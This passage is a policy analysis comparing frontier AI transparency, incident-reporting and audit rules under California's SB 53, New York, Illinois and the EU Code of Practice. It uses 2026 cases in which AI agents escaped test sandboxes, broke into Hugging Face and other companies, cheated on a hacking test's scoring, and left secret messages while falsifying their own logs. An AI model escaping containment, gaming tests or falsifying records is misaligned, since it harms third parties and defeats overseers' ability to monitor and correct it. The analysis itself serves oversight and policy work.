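Signatories next decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria they must have set out in their frameworks. These criteria are normally based on tiers of capability. For biological weapons, a company might define one tier as helping a novice follow a published method and a higher tier as helping an expert design a new agent. It must add a safety margin, since tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. A signatory may go ahead only if it judges every identified risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model,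 restrict it, or keep it off the market. Under SB 53, a developer has to hold a model back only if its own framework commits it to do so.

The signatory records all this in a Model Report, which includes:

- a description of the model, its abilities and how the developer expects people to use it;
- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
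- the methods and results of the tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
- the safety and security mitigations;
- reports by any external evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

The random samples let a regulator check whether a test measured what the developer claims it did, which a percentage in a public summary does not. The AI Office should normally receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A signatory acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. It must update the report when it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

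The public gets less information than the AI Office because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSIS finds that the American state laws and international approaches share core priorities, but they distribute the information differently. Californians can read a company's whole framework apart from redactions, but their state never receives some of the evidence available to the AI Office.

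### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published a system card the same day. The table compares SB 53's main requirements with the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The body of the card contains more information, but the marks apply only to the summary because it is the part a busy official or journalist is most likely to read.

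| SB 53 item | What the executive summary contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 22 September 2026 | Met |
| Intended uses | Gains in coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks | General terms |
| Restrictions on use | A reference to the Usage Policy, with biological and cyber safeguards | General terms |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks | Met |
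| Results | Able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones; far from replacing Anthropic's researchers; "low" risk of catastrophe from misalignment; no sign that it can develop novel cyberattack capabilities | Met, but the misalignment result is general |
| Third-party involvement | External testing gave results consistent with Anthropic's view on automated research | General terms |
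| Other steps under the framework | The same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, and a wider margin against attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards | Met |

Other documents add detail to some of the summary's general answers. On restrictions, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and lets organisations apply for wider access to do biological research. On misalignment, the summary refers readers to the August *Risk Report*, which bases its argument on eight claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can't judge whether the word "low" is justified without reading that argument.

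Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names two of the external evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Readers need to know these conditions because SB 53 requires a summary of the extent to which outsiders took part.

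Anthropic bases much of its reasoning on comparisons with models it has already assessed. On biological weapons, it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had led the company to place Mythos below the higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, likewise concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. This approach saves work and is reasonable if the first assessment was sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the later ones.

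SB 53 doesn't require much of what the summary covers. Anthropic also reported on child safety, mental health, election integrity, political even-handedness and needless refusals. Some results were unfavourable. Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. When it worked as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A company that published only the legal minimum could leave out most of these results.

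### Should developers set their own thresholds?

Supporters of self-set rules argue that testing methods change too quickly for legislation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that included hard problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built a new test from some of the hardest problems and planted a second answer in the surrounding test equipment that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At maximum effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, and the newer Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautioned that this gives limited evidence about other tasks, but it designed the test and published results by 3 September, less than two months after the attack and faster than a legislature could have done.

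The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defends SB 53 on similar grounds, as a flexible framework that companies fill in as they establish best practices. Lawfare points out that the law also binds companies that had not followed such practices voluntarily, citing xAI as an example. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also favour the "trust but verify" approach. Some people who worked on their study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, so the study had well-informed contributors, but some are no longer outsiders.

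The speed of change is a good reason to let developers choose their tests but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk other people must bear, because the number of deaths the public will tolerate doesn't change with each new benchmark. A defender of letting developers make both choices could reply that the two are hard to separate. Deciding what level of hacking ability is too dangerous requires knowing how well defences work and how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards, and developers currently know more about this than any state agency does.

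Critics also object that a vague framework is hard to breach. For example, one developer might promise not to release a model that scores above 60% on a named biological weapons test until an outside team has failed to bypass its safeguards. Another might promise to apply appropriate safeguards where it considers the risk of biological weapons significant. An investigator could check the first promise quickly, but would have to dispute the company's judgement to show a breach of the second. Since the state can penalise a developer for breaking a promise, company lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

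New York's requirement of detail partly addresses the problem of vague frameworks, and its new office can add publication requirements by regulation. SB 53 gives no California agency an express power to set the level of detail in frameworks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues count that level among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law, and they expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Public comparison may also encourage precision, because a vague framework looks worse beside a precise one, but only if customers, investors or officials care about the difference.

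A company can also weaken its own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such an update may correct a poorly drawn threshold or loosen one so the company can release its next model, and outsiders have only the company's explanation to judge by. Before SB 53, a developer could drop a promise without comment. The law at least makes it publish and justify changes to its legally required framework.

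That protection covers only the framework the developer publishes under the law. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under both its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. A company with two documents like these can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them would not by itself violate SB 53.

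Even a precise threshold may depend on judgement if the tests no longer measure what matters. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the model had reached the top of Anthropic's tests of autonomy and that the company was "going on vibes". For its successor, Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on internal measures, which did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. METR's tests gave some outside support for that conclusion, but METR had ten days of access, which can't replace months of observing how a company's researchers work.

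Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that if officials learn through disclosure that a catastrophe is imminent, they need the legal authority to respond quickly. Better frameworks would not provide that authority. A developer could report honestly that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and SB 53 would give the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop the release.

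## Reporting of incidents to governments

Developers use incident reports to tell governments what a model has already done, whereas safety frameworks and transparency reports describe what they expect from it. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and the EU's Code of Practice all require incident reports, but they differ on which events developers must report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company notified EU authorities, while California officials concluded that state law required no report.

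*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an "incident" as any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss. This is a working definition, and the paper notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. The American state laws use a much narrower definition that leaves out most near misses.

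### The steps from detection to follow-up

An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of monitoring, so a developer that watches its agents closely will find more to report than one that doesn't. Members of the public can also send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

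The developer then decides whether the event meets the legal definition. It usually knows far more about the event than anyone else, and if it decides not to report, officials may never learn of the decision and so be unable to question it.

A developer must report a qualifying incident within a fixed period. In California, the period starts from "discovering" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the statute doesn't define that word. A developer might discover an incident when an engineer sees strange network traffic, when investigators trace it to a model, or when lawyers conclude that the event qualifies. These moments can be weeks apart. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before it announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Under the Code of Practice,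 the period starts when a company learns that its model was involved, which is clearer but still lets a company delay the deadline by investigating slowly.

California's reporting form requires only four things, according to the statute reproduced by AGORA: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A developer could probably comply in a hundred words and may send more information later. Signatories of the Code must supply much more, including the chain of events, the harm, their response and an analysis of the root cause. They must also update the EU AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

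In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must consider the risks to trade secrets and security before it shares a report with other parts of government. The office must review each developer's report, but SB 53 doesn't oblige it to investigate the incident or require the developer to fix the cause. If the federal government creates reporting rules that are at least as strict, the office may let developers satisfy the state's rules by following the federal ones.

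### Triggers and deadlines

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
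| SB 315, Illinois (from 1 January 2028) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Code of Practice (in force) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
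| | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted New York's shorter deadline when its law and California's were both still bills. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the Illinois deadlines and starting date. The EU allows a company ten days to report a death but only two to report a crippled power grid. Its deadlines make more sense as a measure of how quickly other people need a warning than of how bad the harm is.

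The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis first published by Lawfare. In California's wording, the term covers four kinds of event:

- **Weight theft causing injury:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury".
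- **Realised catastrophic risk:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control causing injury:** "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception of the developer:** a model "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

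Only the last of these can cover an event that has not yet harmed anyone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments to SB 53 had reduced some categories to events that "actually result in harm". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt, and by then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the theft.

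The 24-hour rule leaves this gap open because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents and pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the thieves were about to use the stolen model in an attack, the danger alone wouldn't trigger the rule.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only connection to the outside was a service that fetches software packages. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, which they had inferred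 might hold the answers to the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

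Snow was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Weight theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and there was none. A realised catastrophic risk can involve carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the law also requires the harm to reach mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

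Deception of the developer is harder to rule out. It has three conditions, and the event must meet all of them.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened, because the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, with limits on its scope requested by OpenAI. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. People use logs to check what a system did, so falsifying one is a fairly clear case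 of subverting monitoring. A defender of OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, and that any effect on the developer's monitoring was incidental.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and hadn't asked the agents to leave the sandbox, attack a real company or falsify their logs, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation, but the statute's wording is narrower.

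An experiment at Anthropic shows what the exclusion covers. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Tricking Anthropic's monitoring software to get out would have been much closer to the behaviour the experiment was designed to produce. Mythos went further than the challenge required and built a multistep route to the wider internet, and it is less clear whether the exclusion would cover those extra steps.

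Finally, the deception must have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and a break-in at a software company falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. The agents showed that they could attack a real company without human direction while concealing some of their actions, which is much of what a catastrophic cyberattack would require. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

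Snow's reading was therefore defensible on 10 August, but it became weaker once the investigators reported that logs had been falsified. It now depends mostly on the condition about catastrophic risk, which is the hardest one for officials to judge without a detailed report. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole design because the law requires a developer to have, before it reports, the information that an incident report is meant to produce.

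### The same case under the other regimes

Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force in July. Even if they had been, their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped, because both laws use California's definition. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to change the outcome next time.

The Code of Practice fits the case better because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is injured. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI may not have thought it had a legal duty to do so, since it also communicated voluntarily with law enforcement in the United States. The EU could not yet have fined OpenAI in July for not reporting, because the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

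If each regime applied and the reporting period began on 21 July, the latest possible date, OpenAI would have had until 24 July to report under a 72-hour rule, 26 July under the Code's five-day rule and 5 August under California's rule. It told the public before any of these dates, so the case is poor evidence that California's deadline is too long. However, a less forthcoming company could have kept quiet, which is a good argument that California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow.

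### Anthropic's three breaches

Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters). Nobody reported any injuries or damage near $1 billion, so again only the deception category could apply.

These tests also measured hacking, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. But the case for requiring a report fails at an earlier point than OpenAI's does, on whether the models deceived the developer. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. If that mistake left real companies within reach, a model could attack them without deceiving anyone at Anthropic. Even though three outside companies suffered break-ins, SB 53 doesn't require a report unless evidence emerges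 that the models hid their actions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* likewise concludes that none of the breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the law. Mission Local adds another breach from May, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website, and which became public only when Reuters later reported it. California's definition depends on injury and deception, while the companies whose systems the agents entered would presumably care more about the intrusion itself.

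### What breach-notification and securities rules already catch

Some AI incidents fall under older American laws that apply to companies generally. Merken and Scarcella list the main ones:

| Rule | When it applies | Main limit for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission disclosure | A public company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors; it then has four business days | Doesn't cover private companies or incidents too small to matter to investors |
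| State breach-notification laws, in all 50 states | A breach exposes certain types of personal information | Doesn't cover breaches that expose only code, test answers or other business data |
| Federal rules for sectors such as health care and finance | Personal information is compromised | Covers only certain companies |
| Federal Trade Commission powers over unfair or deceptive practices | A company misrepresents its safety, for example by hiding a known weakness | Allows punishment afterwards but creates no routine duty to report |

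OpenAI was a private company in July, so the securities rule didn't apply. Google or Meta might have to disclose a similar attack by its models, but only if the company judged that investors would care. A break-in that costs a very large company a few million dollars might not qualify, even if it revealed a lot about the model.

Breach-notification laws might have required Hugging Face to contact its users if the agents had taken their personal information, which was still unclear when OpenAI made its announcement. These laws are designed to warn people whose data has leaked, so a notice might say that an intruder obtained names and passwords without explaining that the intruder was an AI agent, how it escaped or whether it could escape again.

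None of these rules covers alarming behaviour that stays inside a laboratory. If an agent disabled its monitoring software during a test and an engineer stopped it before it reached the internet, there would be no data breach, no harmed consumer and perhaps nothing material to investors. The United States has no general duty to report attempts to evade human oversight, though members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require companies to do so.

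### Proposals to widen reporting

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
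6. test safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on training and internal use would change California's law only modestly, because SB 53 already covers incidents with unreleased models and its reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. Including near misses would have a larger effect, since the law's conditions on injury and deception exclude most laboratory incidents.

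Better attribution could have helped OpenAI learn sooner that the intruder Hugging Face had discovered was OpenAI's own. The July agents reportedly falsified some of the records that investigators would need, so preserving data would help only if agents couldn't alter it. SB 53's rule on keeping unredacted documents doesn't cover incident logs.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so a company could reasonably decide that it excludes many near misses.

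On 18 September, California's Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. It proposes widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also proposes letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

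None of this was law in early December 2026. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature was due to return on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to carry the plan through. In August, OpenAI had called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

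A 48-hour deadline would be valuable when other companies could still defend themselves. But two days after finding that its agents had attacked someone, a developer might not know how they got out, what they took or whether any were still active, and the engineers who could answer would be busy stopping them. Where fast reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report after the incident. For this to work, California would have to make the fuller report compulsory, because at present a developer "may" amend its first report but does not have to. California would also have to widen its definition of a reportable incident. On Snow's reading, no report was due in July under the present definition, so a 48-hour deadline would have made no difference.

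### Over-reporting

Near misses are common in AI testing. Arnold and Llerena note that earlier in 2026 METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a month and an agent tries to break a rule in one of every 10,000. If each attempt counted as a near miss, the developer would have to file 1,000 reports a month, and a small state office would struggle to find the few that mattered. Singer, Bateman and colleagues consider how to sort incident information one of the important choices California has to make, but they also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

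Arnold and Llerena would choose events by how much the government or the public is likely to learn from them. They would include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. This aim is sensible but hard to turn into a legal test, because a developer can always say that it expected the result. An easier test would be whether an agent entered a computer system outside the developer's control without permission. Developers could report each such event separately and give only regular totals for the attempts that their safeguards stopped. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches and the hijacked German website would all need individual reports. An agent that nearly escaped would appear only in the totals, so the government would still need a separate category for close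 calls that revealed a new danger.

Voluntary reports could supplement the compulsory ones. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses, for example, and SB 53 already invites voluntary reports for models below its threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds as separate parts of a reporting system. But from voluntary reports alone, officials would learn mainly about the companies that choose to take part. When KQED covered the July attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Other developers may have had better containment or weaker models, or been less willing to disclose escapes.

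### Legal exposure

A company that reports its own failure to the government may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit. This is a real concern, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in November. Lawyers will therefore tend to advise developers to read the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly, report late and write as little as the form allows.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If a safe harbour only stopped the state from using a prompt and truthful report as evidence against the company that filed it, the company would have less reason to hide the incident, and the state could still investigate and prove its case by other means. Also protecting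 the company from liability for the incident itself would weaken its incentive to prevent attacks. OpenAI, for example, could have escaped a claim by Hugging Face by filing a report.

Even under the narrower protection, prosecutors may find it difficult to show that their evidence didn't originate in the report. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is therefore reasonable. A pilot could test whether companies report earlier and more fully when they have some protection, which is the only benefit that would justify making prosecution harder.

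### Confidential and public reports

California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law and does not require the state to tell the public when it receives one. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because so few companies train frontier models. Anyone who follows the news could identify the developer from a mention of agents that broke into a platform for sharing AI models, so the office may have to make its report too vague to be useful.

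There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A full report on the July attack would have described an unknown flaw in the package service, the route through OpenAI's network and the methods used against Hugging Face. Publishing it before engineers had fixed the weaknesses would have helped other attackers. Collecting such details in a government office also creates a target for spies, and the risk grows as states require more detailed reports and share them with more agencies.

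But much of what people learned from the Hugging Face case depended on publication. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, independent critics and employees of rival laboratories examined the known facts and asked how hard the sandbox had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received, whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs and how quickly it had told the victims. A small state office might not have thought of all these questions. Other companies also needed to know such an attack was possible so they could check their own systems for signs of it.

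Much of the conflict is about timing. Publishing a software flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, which may take days or weeks, but it is usually safe to disclose almost immediately that a model attacked another company. A law could therefore require a detailed confidential report within days and a public account once the developer has repaired the weaknesses, with a fixed deadline so that slow repairs can't delay publication indefinitely. Details of how a model helped with a biological weapon might never be safe to publish, because biological vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software can.

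## Checks on what companies disclose: auditors, regulators and whistleblowers

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, runs its own tests and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Readers can check that its published documents cover the required subjects, but they can't tell whether it ran the tests as described or left out the worst results. In August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

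Auditors can compare a company's claims with its internal records, but the company usually chooses the auditor. Regulators can demand those records where the law allows it, but they have to know what to ask for. Employees often already know when a claim is false, but they may lose their jobs if they say so.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California enacted two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI models (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

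| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The assessed company may pay market rates, whatever the result | Auditors pay the state an annual registration fee |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No duty to send them to the state | The audited company |
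| Main date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Register due by 1 January 2029 |

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare thousands of test results with a published summary, or to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

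The auditor must report whether, in its view, the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material departures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report with its own redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted version, and the law doesn't entitle them to an unredacted copy even if they ask for the report.

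Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the auditor verifies compliance and doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe. If a framework promises one easy test for biological risks, the developer keeps that promise by running the test. The audit also covers only the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, while the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different part. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them to the state.

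California's verification organisations could do more, because SB 813 is about assessing the risks of a model in operation. Applicants must tell the state which benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the state must set out how it will suspend organisations that misrepresent their work, develop conflicts of interest or fail to protect data. Each organisation reports every year to the Government Operations Agency and the legislature on its own methods and funding, but not on the models it has assessed.

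A developer has little reason to volunteer for such an assessment. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill offered a strong incentive. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. The change was sensible, since companies would have looked for the most lenient certifier, but it leaves the scheme dependent on pressure from customers, insurers or later legislation.

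From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law, and anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but under the final version an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company soon afterwards, provided they hadn't discussed the job during the audit. Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to implement both California laws faster, according to Random Lengths News.

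### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what an outside check can find when the company sets its limits. No law required OpenAI to admit outside investigators, but it invited METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could redact the analysis, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise,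 it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation covered 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July, and concentrated on the last seven, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reported.

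The investigators still found a great deal about the agents. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the work that the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. Transcripts are the main record of what an agent did and why, so a future auditor who relies on them alone could miss the worst behaviour.

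Under the agreement, the public got a detailed account of what the agents did but learned much less about whether OpenAI had behaved responsibly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but had hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, also validated key findings. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI on how to prevent another attack, so it was not an independent judge of the company's response.

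According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation should find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. Commenting on the investigation, one reader of the forum LessWrong wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the federal National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash, and suggested a legal requirement if they refuse.

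The Illinois audit would fill only part of this gap. From 2028, an auditor could examine the matters OpenAI excluded, because a framework must cover both safeguards and the response to critical safety incidents. But the auditor won't have to reconstruct what a group of agents did or trace it to their training, and an annual audit might begin many months after an attack.

### Embedded evaluators

Some of this would be easier if evaluators spent longer inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised his company would do the same. An evaluator who works at a developer for months could watch how staff respond to a warning and see tests that are never reported in a system card. Evaluators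 who visit for a week have to rely much more on what the company shows them.

The promises had made little difference by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. METR had only brief access to the model, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Ten days was too short to judge the promises, but later releases will be a fair test. SB 53 does not require developers to host evaluators. A developer can withdraw access whenever it likes unless it binds itself by writing the commitment into its safety framework. The White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies accepted external auditors, is also voluntary.

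### Who should choose the auditor?

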